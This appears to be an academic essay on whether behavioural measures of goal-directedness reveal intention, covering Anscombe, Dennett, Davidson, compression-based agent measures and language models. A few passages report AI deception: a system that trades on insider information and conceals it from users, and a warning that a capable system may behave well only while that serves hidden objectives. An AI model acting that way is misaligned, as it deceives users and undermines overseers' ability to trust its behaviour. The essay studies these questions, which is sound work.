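# Behavioural measures of goal-directedness and intention as a mental state

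## What goal-directed behaviour and intention mean

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal. Intention is being set on bringing something about. In everyday life, people infer intention from goal-directed behaviour without noticing. For example, a woman who keeps walking toward the station presumably intends to get there. In recent years, computer scientists have found ways to calculate goal-directedness from behaviour. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what an intention is, and philosophers of action now usually consider it a state of mind. It is harder to determine how much can be learned about that state of mind from calculations of goal-directedness.

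Take a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it goes one way or the other. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use this mouse to introduce a score for how much better than chance the hypothesis "it is after the cheese" predicts its movements. A mouse that goes to the cheese every time scores 0.69 nats, one that goes there four times in five scores 0.19, and one that picks a side at random scores zero. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. One fair binary choice carries about 0.69 of them, so the perfectly reliable mouse scores as high as a single left-or-right decision allows.)

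So one can measure numerically how well "it is after the cheese" fits what the mouse does. It is not obvious that this measurement is enough to settle whether the mouse intends to get the cheese, or that it even helps to settle it.

### The basic terms

A policy is the rule, possibly probabilistic, for what a system does in each situation. "Go towards the cheese with probability 0.8" is a policy for the mouse. A policy covers situations that have not come up yet as well as those that have, but it describes only behaviour.

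A utility function gives each outcome a number, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The function is a hypothesis about what the mouse is optimising, and it doesn't require the mouse's brain to represent those numbers.

A causal model is a graph of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. Here the variables are the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The position influences the move, and together they determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. Unlike a table of correlations, a causal model can be used to predict the effects of interventions, which are changes that someone imposes from outside. For example, it can be used to predict what would happen if an experimenter arranged for the mouse to get cheese whichever way it turned. MacDermott and colleagues use causal models because they take pursuing a goal to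 be a matter of having a particular effect on the world, which is a common but not universal view in philosophy.

The remaining term, "represented goal" or "directive representation", is the only one that refers to something inside the animal. A representation stands for something else, which is its content. Names, pictures and beliefs all have content, and what they stand for need not exist. A hungry mouse, for example, might look for cheese that someone has already removed. Some representations record how things are, and others direct what happens. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the error is in the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the error is in the shopping. A represented goal is like the shopper's list.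 It is an inner state whose content is an outcome and whose function is to bring that outcome about.

### Three uses of "intention"

Anscombe began with three ways people talk about intention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from the same three. The first is intention for the future. A man who says on Monday that he is going to fill a house's water tank on Thursday has such an intention, even if he has done nothing yet to carry it out. The second is acting intentionally, as he does on Thursday when he works the pump handle on purpose rather than by a twitch of the arm. The third is the intention with which he acts, which is to fill the tank.

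In Anscombe's own version of the story, the man moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps to replenish a house's water supply, and replenishes the supply with poisoned water to poison the people in the house. Each answer to the question "Why?" describes the same movement in terms of a further purpose, and Anscombe held that the last description gives the intention of all the earlier ones.

It follows that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who strikes a man intentionally and, with the same blow, strikes his father unintentionally. Anscombe thought the same was true of animals. Richter (2020), in *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It*, recalls her example of a bird that lands to peck at seed on a twig that someone has smeared with sticky lime. The bird lands on the twig intentionally but in the lime unintentionally.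 Something similar holds for the mouse if the cheese in the grid sits on a trap.

Each of the three uses can apply without the others. A man can intend to pump on Thursday and have done nothing about it yet, and he can waggle the handle intentionally with no further aim. Foreseen side effects are harder to classify. Suppose someone pays the man to pump, he learns that the water is poisoned, and he carries on because it is his job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he poisons the household intentionally although he does not intend to. Anscombe held that "I was only doing my job" is not the sort of answer by which she had defined intentional action, which suggests that he does not poison them intentionally. She did not think that the word had three meanings. Intention does not always concern the future, since a man can be pumping intentionally right now, but someone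 who looked only at plans might conclude that it does. Such mistakes convinced her that there was one concept, which philosophers understood badly.

Formal work on intention usually covers only one of the three. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formalise the intention with which an agent acts, meaning the outcomes that give the agent its reasons, and leave out intentional action and intentions for the future. That choice is sensible for anyone working from behaviour, because an intention for the future is hard to detect from a policy. The policy specifies what the mouse will do at the junction tomorrow, but not whether the mouse already intends to do it today.

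All three uses differ from "intentionality", a technical term that causes much confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, which evokes a mind aimed at an object like a bow. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. Beliefs, hopes and fears all have intentionality. If a mouse has beliefs, its belief that the cheese is on the left is about the cheese, but it isn't an intention to do anything. Intending is one of many states with intentionality, and its special role is in producing action.

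Some recent writing on AI uses "intentionality" in yet another sense. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) defines it as a behavioural profile made up of purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, which is much closer to goal-directedness than to aboutness.

### Two families of view

One family of views links having a goal to how well ascribing that goal predicts behaviour. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires whenever doing so helps to predict it, a strategy he called the intentional stance. MacDermott and colleagues start from the standard theory of agency, in which agency is the capacity for action that mental states such as goals explain. Following Dennett, they hold that we may ascribe such states when doing so is useful for prediction. This turns a question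 about the mouse's mind into one about prediction error, which a computer can calculate. It also lets the same method apply to a mouse, a robot or a piece of software without prior agreement about what minds are. However, the result depends on how the investigator sets up the model. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the same mouse to ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow still counts as wanting cheese. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, and that a score measures only the fit between a formal model and the system it models.

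The other family of accounts defines intention by what produces the behaviour. To intend to get the cheese is to be in an inner state that represents getting it and guides movement accordingly. The Stanford entry on intention calls this general approach, which explains intentional action through a mental state, "now orthodox in action theory". Donald Davidson adopted it after first trying to do without such a state, and Michael Bratman developed it by treating intentions as plans. On this view, the reliable mouse could score 0.69 without intending anything, if whatever turns it towards the cheese does not represent getting the cheese. A mouse with a blocked nose could also intend to get the cheese but score zero, because it has no idea where the cheese is and wanders left and right at random.

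Some philosophers of action deny that intention is fundamentally a mental state. Anscombe argued that calling an action intentional does not mention any extra feature that accompanies it. Intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Holton's *Anscombe I* picks out a passage where she says that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning would in general be absurd as a description of actual mental processes. She values the account for setting out a pattern of means and ends, which she thinks every action done with an intention has, and which she had already found in her example of the man at the pump. Michael Thompson, and Richard Moran with Martin Stone, have since defended the idea that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little progress there has been. The idea gets some support from English, in which one can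 say on Monday, "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday."

The view is hard to apply to mistakes and negative aims. A walker who intends to take the shortest route home but has made a wrong turn still has that intention, yet it is hard to see how she can be on the way to taking the shortest route. Someone who intends not to be hit by a car on the way home is not obviously in the middle of any action of not being hit.

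These philosophers explain intention without the inner state, but that does not mean their accounts support the behavioural scores. Anscombe's pumper knows what he is doing without observing himself, and he can say why he is doing it. A policy can score highly without either ability.

How this applies to the mouse is disputed, because a mouse cannot answer the question "Why?". Anscombe allowed that animals have intentions even though they cannot express them. Her readers disagree about what makes it right to ascribe one intention to an animal rather than another. Moran and Stone appeal to the descriptions that language-users apply to the animal. Martin Gustafsson objects that this would make animal intention a kind of fiction, and appeals instead to what is good for the species. Richter finds fault with both accounts. Dogs try to eat chocolate, which is bad for them, and anyone watching can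 see that they intend to eat it. If Richter is right, behaviour sometimes shows an intention quite directly. But Richter has in mind an observer who can already recognise a living animal, and it is a further step to claim that a number computed from a policy can show an intention in the same way.

### What turns on the answer

Responsibility is the most practical of the issues. Criminal law often requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a harmful act. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reports a tentative proposal by Abbott and Sarch that an AI might meet this requirement if it had goals, formed strategies for reaching them, and knowingly broke legal rules that applied to it. Applying that proposal requires knowing what it means for an AI to have a goal.

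Others avoid settling the question, with proposals that do not require the machine to intend anything. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts treat an AI's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, to trace fault to the people who built or used the system. If developers had designed a reward function expressly to evade copyright protection, that would be evidence of their specific intent. An instruction to maximise user engagement at all costs might point only to recklessness or negligence. Chiappetta and Mahari would rate a system from 0 to 4 on each of their five features, average the ratings, and call for closer human oversight as the average rises. A score may well be good enough for deciding how closely to watch a system, but that does not justify using it to blame the system.

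The problem is sharper for deception, because the traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that flips one coin to determine whether it will trade on insider information and another to determine whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it states that it will trade and will not admit it. This output looks like a plan to deceive, but the system did not choose concealment for its effect on anyone. Weighting the coins to produce this output more often would not make it any more intentional.

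*AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects, as signals that systematically induce false beliefs to the signaller's advantage, and so avoids the question of intention. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by contrast, holds that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) worry that observers too easily read too much into behaviour. They point to the ape-language projects of the 1960s and 1970s, in which researchers mistook strings of signs for sentences. The longest string from the chimpanzee Nim had sixteen signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. When the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

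Whether a system deserves credit for an outcome may depend on whether it was aiming at that outcome, and perhaps on whether it intended it. Few people would credit a mouse with an accomplishment if it found cheese by accident. Existing law offers little help. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), which Mukherjee and Chang cite, a US appeals court held that only a natural person can be an inventor. The court was interpreting the word "individual" in the Patent Act and did not need to consider what the machine was trying to do.

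### The central question

Two mice could follow the same policy in the grid but work differently inside. One might have an inner state that represents having the cheese and steers the mouse until it gets there. The other might have a reflex that turns its body towards the stronger smell, with nothing inside it that represents getting the cheese. The score that MacDermott and colleagues define depends on the policy, the causal model and the utility function, so both mice get 0.69. Someone who thinks that goals are whatever best predicts behaviour would say that either both mice have the goal or neither does, while someone who thinks that intending requires a represented goal would say that only the first mouse could intend to get the cheese.

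*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as AI systems grow more capable, because a system with different internal objectives may behave well for as long as doing so serves them. It is therefore unclear whether a high score for goal-directedness shows an intention or only the outward pattern of optimisation.

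## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a system really does have beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity, and that nothing more is needed. He draws on two views of belief and thinks each is half right. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, which is either in the body or not, whatever an observer guesses. On the second, it is like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett holds that whether someone has a belief is an objective matter, but that the only way to confirm it is to see how well the rational-agent strategy predicts what they do. He had introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which already included intentions among the states one could ascribe, and he returned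 to it in a handbook chapter, *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

### The three stances

Dennett calls his strategies for prediction "stances". Someone who takes the physical stance works out what a thing consists of and what is acting on it, and then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Such predictions are reliable only while the clock works as designed, so predicting what it would do if pumped full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

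A predictor who takes the intentional stance ignores the system's design as well. The predictor asks what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then expects it to do whatever would be rational. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to credit the system with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. His rule for people's desires is to start with things like survival, food and comfort, and add a desire for whatever they believe to be the best means to those ends. False beliefs and self-destructive desires are possible, but they need a special explanation. These rules stop the predictor from inventing whatever beliefs and desires would fit the behaviour.

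A simple thermostat can be described from three stances. From the physical stance, a metal strip bends as it cools until it closes a switch, and current flows to the boiler. From the design stance, the device turns the boiler on when the room falls below the temperature on the dial. From the intentional stance, it wants the room to be at 65 degrees, believes the room is colder than that, and thinks closing the switch will help. All three give the same prediction, and the intentional stance adds almost nothing to the design stance.

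Nobody, though, could follow the currents through a chess computer's circuits fast enough to predict its move. Someone with a copy of the program could in principle work through it by hand, but this would take far longer than the game, and a human opponent rarely has the program. The opponent can instead reason that the computer won't take the knight, because it can see that it would then lose its rook. Such reasoning doesn't always single out one move, but it usually cuts several dozen legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

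The strategy can seem too easy to apply. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett rules it out because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

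In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a more demanding test, the unity condition. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Physiologists are unlikely to find anything that these episodes share with one another and not with the rest of the animal's behaviour, whereas describing them all as looking for food does unite them. The thermostat does badly on this test because the same strip closes the same switch every time, so the mechanical description already covers every case.

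### Why Dennett thinks the patterns are real

A description can be useful without being true, so Dennett needed an argument that the intentional stance describes something real. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with pictures of 900 dots. A program prints each picture as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black with ten white in each row to make five black bars. It also prints some dots in the wrong colour at random, from 1 per cent in the cleanest picture to 50 per cent in the noisiest.

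Anyone can transmit such a picture by sending every dot, which takes 900 bits. For the cleanest picture, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer. If the sender codes the exceptions as efficiently as possible, they take about 73 bits on average when 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, 422 bits at 10 per cent and 730 bits at 25 per cent. At 50 per cent they take the full 900, so mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the message. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description. If someone rewrote the dots as a string of digits, most people would no longer notice the bars, but the shorter description would still exist.

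His next example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It uses a grid of square cells, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. At the next step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three will be on, and any other cell will be off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid. Some clusters of cells glide across it and others "eat" the gliders. In principle, one could assemble enough of these clusters into a general-purpose computer that could run a chess program, though it would occupy around ten trillion cells.

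Someone watching the grid could then predict it in two ways. They could apply the rule to trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, which is never wrong but takes too long to be practical. Or they could work out how the cells encode chess positions, think of a good move for White, and predict the cells that stand for it. This method is short but sometimes wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. A person who wanted a short method but ignored the chess would have to guess, and would do far worse.

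The goal that "best" predicts behaviour is the one that gives good predictions with a tiny fraction of the effort physics would need, even though physics would always be more accurate. The next step towards a measure is to quantify that saving. The saving is not enough by itself, because, as the philosopher of science James McAllister points out, Dennett also asks whether a pattern is projectable, meaning that it carries over to new cases. Astrologers have an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett observes that nobody has ever got rich by betting on them, only by selling them to others.

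### Whether having a goal depends on who is looking

A good engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without thinking of it as wanting anything. A layman might not be able to, but it would be strange if whether the thermostat had a desire depended on who was observing it. Robert Nozick raised the same problem about people. He imagined Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street, down to the ink marks on the ticker tape, by tracking particles. If they never need the intentional stance, perhaps human beings have beliefs and goals only relative to observers who cannot make such predictions.

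Dennett replies that the Martians could predict every movement and still miss a real regularity. Suppose they predict how a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords will move as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They miss the regularity if they don't know that countless other movements, by him or somebody else, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way. Dennett also imagines a human and a Martian who overhear a woman on the phone asking her husband, who is bringing his boss to dinner, to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every near-collision on the way, and cannot understand how anyone could do it with so little information.

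Dennett concludes that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it works is not up to them. This seems right, and it answers the charge that goals would vanish if observers were cleverer, because the Martians could still use the shorter description. But it does not settle which description an observer should use. One person may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a complicated pattern with few. Dennett accepts that both could make money betting on their patterns, and that two interpretations of the same person might do equally well while disagreeing in important cases. Dennett could grant Rajcic and Søgaard that the investigator chooses the model and still hold that goal-directedness is objective, since how well the chosen model predicts does not depend on the investigator's wishes.

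### Was Dennett an instrumentalist or a behaviourist?

Critics have often read Dennett as an instrumentalist, for whom beliefs and goals are convenient fictions, and some of his own writing supports that reading. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a 1987 passage in which he describes an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking" there are no beliefs or desires, although people cannot manage without talking about them. But in *True Believers* he had already called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon. He admitted there that he had sometimes invited a relativist reading and said he wanted to discourage it.

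In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful in physics. One critic objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another that they are perfectly real. Dennett calls his own position "mild realism" and places it between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only in the eyes of the beholders. He declines to choose between the labels "realism" and "instrumentalism", but he is not a pure instrumentalist, because he thinks that a pattern exists whether or not anybody notices it and that the Martians are wrong to overlook it.

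The charge of behaviourism is harder to dismiss. *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994) replies to fourteen essays on Dennett's work, including one titled "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism". Dennett writes that all there is to being a true believer is being a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. This criterion looks behaviourist because it sets no condition on what is inside the system.

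Dennett answers that the criterion indirectly constrains a system's internal workings, and he uses a thermostat as his example. A simple thermostat has no concept of heat or boilers. The same mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train just as well. At most, it believes that something is too much one way or the other. An engineer could give it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop for fuel. Each addition requires more complicated machinery and makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms. Eventually its states fit only one sort of surroundings, and it becomes natural to say that it represents them. Dennett sees "no magic moment" in the progression from the thermostat to a human being.

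He even thought some loose version of Fodor's language of thought would probably prove correct, because it is hard to see how else a finite brain could handle so many situations. But he treated this as a second empirical claim, separate from the claim that the pattern in behaviour is real. Good design can produce an orderly pattern without any inner copy of it. Birds' wings, for example, conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a representation of them.

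For Dennett, then, a system's predictability makes it true that the system has a goal, and what is inside the system explains why it is predictable. He is a behaviourist about what having a goal is, but not about what explains the predictability. A defender of represented goals disagrees with him about what having a goal is. The Martian argument gives that defender good reason to accept that there is a pattern in what people do, but no reason yet to accept that having a goal consists in the pattern rather than in whatever produces it. A machine that looked up every reply in a gigantic table would make the disagreement clear.

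### Davidson's stricter version

Donald Davidson also thought that an interpreter finds beliefs and desires by making sense of behaviour. His central case is a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. The linguist has to work out what they mean and what they believe at the same time, and can start only by assuming that they are mostly consistent and mostly right about their surroundings. Davidson called this assumption the principle of charity. He thought interpretation always depends on it, because if a creature's supposed attitudes made no rational sense together, there would be no reason to call them beliefs and desires.

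Attitudes also depend on other attitudes. A man cannot intend to fill a tank on Thursday unless he has many beliefs about tanks, water and days of the week. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson concluded that only a creature that can interpret the speech of others has thoughts. By this standard, neither the thermostat nor the mouse with the cheese intends anything, however high it scores for goal-directedness.

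Davidson also required a causal connection. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he pointed out that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A person acts for a reason only if that reason causes the action. He therefore belongs with those who explain action through mental states as well as with the interpretivists.

Like Davidson, Dennett assumes that agents are rational and ascribes beliefs to them in groups. His intentional stance starts from perfect rationality and revises it downward as the evidence requires. Unlike Davidson, he sets no minimum size for the group of beliefs and does not require the agent to have language. Davidson compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature, while Dennett thought that two good interpretations could lead to different predictions.

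### Interpretivism about language models

Large language models are a natural test for the view, because they converse much like humans and their internal workings are hard to follow. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, draw on Dennett and Rorty to argue that people attribute mental states to one another because this gives them a simple way to predict what a complicated mechanism will do. They suggest asking when it would be reasonable to treat a language model the same way, rather than whether it has "real" understanding.

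Other philosophers go further. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that starts from the everyday claim that a chatbot answered someone's question. They argue that answering is an action that requires beliefs and intentions, so if people are justified in saying that the model answered, they are also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald reach a similar conclusion from the way models make up names for things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn in text characters. A new name cannot get its reference from the training data, so it seems to require an intention to refer. Lederman and Mahowald are willing to ascribe that intention if doing so gives the most tractable explanation of the behaviour.

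Cappelen and Dever's argument depends on how literally one takes the everyday description, since people also say that a cash machine refused to give them money. An interpretivist like Dennett would ask how much the ascription helps to predict behaviour, and whether a more modest one would predict it as well.

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks this question and gives a mixed answer. Frankish uses Dennett's approach because it is the most generous to the models, and tries it on ChatGPT 3.5 with questions about the novelist Balzac. The model answers that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then answers that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that a fan called Sally who wants to see where her favourite author was married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these replies without assuming the model believed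 Balzac was married there. In another trial it answered Paris, so the pattern is somewhat noisy. Even so, by this standard the model has millions of beliefs.

Dennett's rule for desires is to ascribe those that a system ought to have given its needs, but Frankish can find no need that a language model would meet by informing or advising anyone. A chess computer raises the same problem. It doesn't play for pleasure or to pass the time, so the simplest account is that it wants to play chess. Frankish proposes that a language model likewise has one basic desire, to play the "chat game" of producing replies that are cooperative by human standards. On this view, it says that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believes this and believes that saying so is a good move, not because it is trying to tell the user anything.

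Prediction alone probably does not support this verdict. "It wants to help the user" and "it wants to make cooperative replies" predict much the same conversation. Frankish prefers the second because it assumes less, and concedes that human talk, taken by itself, might also be best interpreted as a move in the chat game. Interpreters attribute a richer set of desires to people because their talk is connected to everything else they do. The verdict therefore applies to chatbots that only chat. A model that also runs programs and carries out long tasks has more behaviour to explain, and an interpretivist would have to reconsider what it wants.

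### What the view implies for intending

According to Dennett, to believe something is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. On the matching account of intention, a mouse intends to get the cheese if the most predictive interpretation of the mouse includes that intention. Describing a system as having an intention can be useful even if the system doesn't meet this standard. For example, an electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. This description was useful for protecting a water pump, but one can hardly predict much of lightning's behaviour by asking what it wants.

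The view allows for degrees, because the intentional stance predicts some systems much better than others and supports far more specific ascriptions for some than for others. But neither difference measures how firmly a system intends something. A mouse that sometimes misses the cheese scores lower than one that never does, because its behaviour is noisier. An interpreter could still reasonably say that both mice are equally set on the cheese and that the first has a poor sense of smell.

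Another difficulty is that Dennett's recipe predicts action directly from beliefs and desires, which gives intention no separate role. On Monday, two men could have the same beliefs about the water tank and want equally to fill it on Thursday, though only one has decided to. An interpretivist can distinguish them if the decision affects other behaviour, for example if the man who has decided turns down other work for Thursday. If the decision would make no difference to his behaviour in any circumstances, the interpretivist has to say that he has not really decided. Many defenders of inner states would find that hard to accept, though it is also hard to say what such a decision would consist of.

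Frankish adds that people also commit themselves, often in words, to treating some outcome as a goal when they reason about what to do. This may help with the human case, because these commitments, which Frankish calls "superdesires", are closer to what most people mean by intending than a mere tendency to behave in a certain way. But Frankish's account of the corresponding "superbeliefs" still rests on ordinary dispositions, since having a superbelief means believing, in the ordinary way, that one has made the commitment.

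The view must still meet Davidson's demand that the reason cause the action. Dennett argues that patterns do have effects. A restaurant that puts up a sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it. Changing what the sign means to people alters the size of the crowd much more reliably than changing the colour of the letters. Dennett takes this as ordinary evidence of a cause, the kind we get by varying one thing and seeing whether another changes. It shows that people's beliefs affect what they do, without anyone having to find the words "free lunch" in a brain.

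## Measuring goal-directedness by compression and entropy

Dennett counted the bits that a good description saves for pictures of black bars, but not for a system with a goal. Two groups of computer scientists have since proposed ways to do that. Both test how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the goal's predictions with those of a rule for responding to inputs, while MacDermott and colleagues compare them with random guessing. A system can do well on one comparison and badly on the other, so whether it counts as goal-directed can depend on which comparison is used.

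Both methods treat a good prediction and a short description as the same thing, which takes some explaining.

### Why a good prediction is a short description

Suppose someone watches the mouse for a thousand trials and wants to send a record of its moves to a friend who already knows where the cheese was each time. The sender could use one bit per trial, 1 for "towards the cheese" and 0 for "away". If the mouse picks sides at random, no method does better on average. But if both people know that the mouse goes to the cheese four times in five, the sender can use short codes for likely records and long codes for unlikely ones. In the best possible code, an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A move towards the cheese then takes 0.32 bits and a move away takes 2.32, which averages 0.72 bits per trial, or about 720 bits for the whole record instead of 1,000.

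The sender can't send 0.32 of a digit, but can encode all the moves together. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard method for this, called arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives 80 per cent of it to "towards" and 20 per cent to "away". The sender keeps the part that matches the mouse's first move, divides it in the same proportions for the second move, and continues this way to the end of the record. The message consists of just enough binary digits to pick out a number in the final interval. Likely moves leave a wide interval, which takes few digits to pick out. Rounding adds only one or two digits to the whole message.

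Code lengths can also be converted into probabilities. If a code uses L bits for a record, and no codeword is the beginning of another, we can treat 2^−L as the probability of that record. This is the central observation of *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*. It means that saying a goal predicts the behaviour better is the same as saying it lets us write the behaviour down in fewer bits.

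There are only a few short codewords, so most records do not compress. A code can shorten at most one record in 2^k by more than k bits. If the mouse chose sides by tossing a fair coin, the chance of saving more than 20 bits would be less than one in a million. But this holds only if the sender chose the code before seeing the record. Afterwards, anyone can invent a code that represents that record as "1". Dennett's description of his lectern was similarly made to fit behaviour he already knew.

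One way to rule out the trick is to count the length of the description along with the length of the data. Delétang and colleagues, for example, used language models to compress the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 reduced the text to 8.9 per cent of its original size. But recovering the text also requires the model, and with the model included the total was about fourteen times the size of the original.

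### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues formalise Dennett's physical and intentional stances and leave out the design stance. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by its input-output rule, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. Any system can be described both ways, and the measure compares how well the two descriptions work.

They give three informal examples. "It wants to reach the ground" does not explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newtonian physics predicts the curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The third example is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of numbers, but "it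 wants to win at Go" is very short. So a system that only reacts can still count as an agent on this measure.

Researchers already had methods for inferring which goal a person is pursuing from their behaviour, but they assumed that there was one. Orseau and colleagues wanted to calculate the probability that there is a goal, or more exactly, that an agent description is the right kind to use.

The calculation starts with a set of possible devices. Each device assigns a probability to every possible next output, given everything that has happened so far. Multiplying the probabilities a device assigned to the outputs that occurred gives the probability of the whole run of behaviour under that device. The weighted average of these run probabilities over all the devices, called a mixture, is a single figure, D, for how well device descriptions predict the run.

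The agents need an extra step, because a goal does not by itself specify what a system will do. For each goal, the method computes which actions would be best in the given environment. It then assumes that the agent takes some other action with probability ε and a best action otherwise. Because the agent's competence is unknown, the method averages the probability of the run over all values of ε from 0 to 1, and then over all the goals. The result is A, the probability of the run under the agent mixture.

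Before seeing any behaviour, Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal probability. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D).

Each mixture gives more weight to shorter descriptions. In the most general version, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, a description that takes L bits to write gets a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight. The total code length for a description is its own length plus the length of the behaviour when encoded using that description. The mixture's code length is never greater than the smallest of these totals. The description's length stays the same as the run gets longer, so it matters less and less.

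This version has a theoretical problem. A programming language that can express every device can also express a program that takes a goal and works out the best actions, and that program is itself a device. An agent's description as a device is therefore longer than its description as an agent by at most a fixed amount, the length of the planning program. The evidence in favour of "agent" cannot exceed that amount, however long the observer watches.

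Orseau and colleagues suggest using different weights, the speed prior, which also penalises descriptions that take a long time to run. Planning is slow, so a device description that imitates an agent receives a large penalty. But agent descriptions are still not penalised for planning, so almost anything might now look like an agent. They propose to compensate by adding a penalty to agent descriptions, for example by counting the length of a goal twice. No fact about a system seems able to settle how large this added penalty should be.

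### What the grid-world trials found

The experiments avoid these problems by using small, fixed sets of descriptions. A triangle moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, along a path the experimenter chooses. There are four possible agents, one for each balloon. The devices respond only to the triangle's last move and the type of cell in front of it. Six types of cell and four last moves give 24 situations, and so more than 10^14 deterministic rules.

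The device mixture can be calculated without listing all those rules, because it has a simple formula. In a new situation, it gives each move probability 1/4. If the triangle has been in a situation n times and has always made the same move there, the mixture gives that move probability (n + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. The triangle's behaviour therefore has a short description if it keeps returning to a few situations and always makes the same move in each.

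The agent mixture gives a direct route a short code. For a 20-step path to a balloon with exactly one best move at each step, averaging over error rates would take ln 21, or 3.0 nats, and identifying which of the four balloons is the target would add at most 1.4. Random guessing would take 1.39 nats per step, or 27.7 in all.

Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log likelihoods, which are the description lengths in nats. Lower numbers are better.

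| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Went round in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took a detour to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

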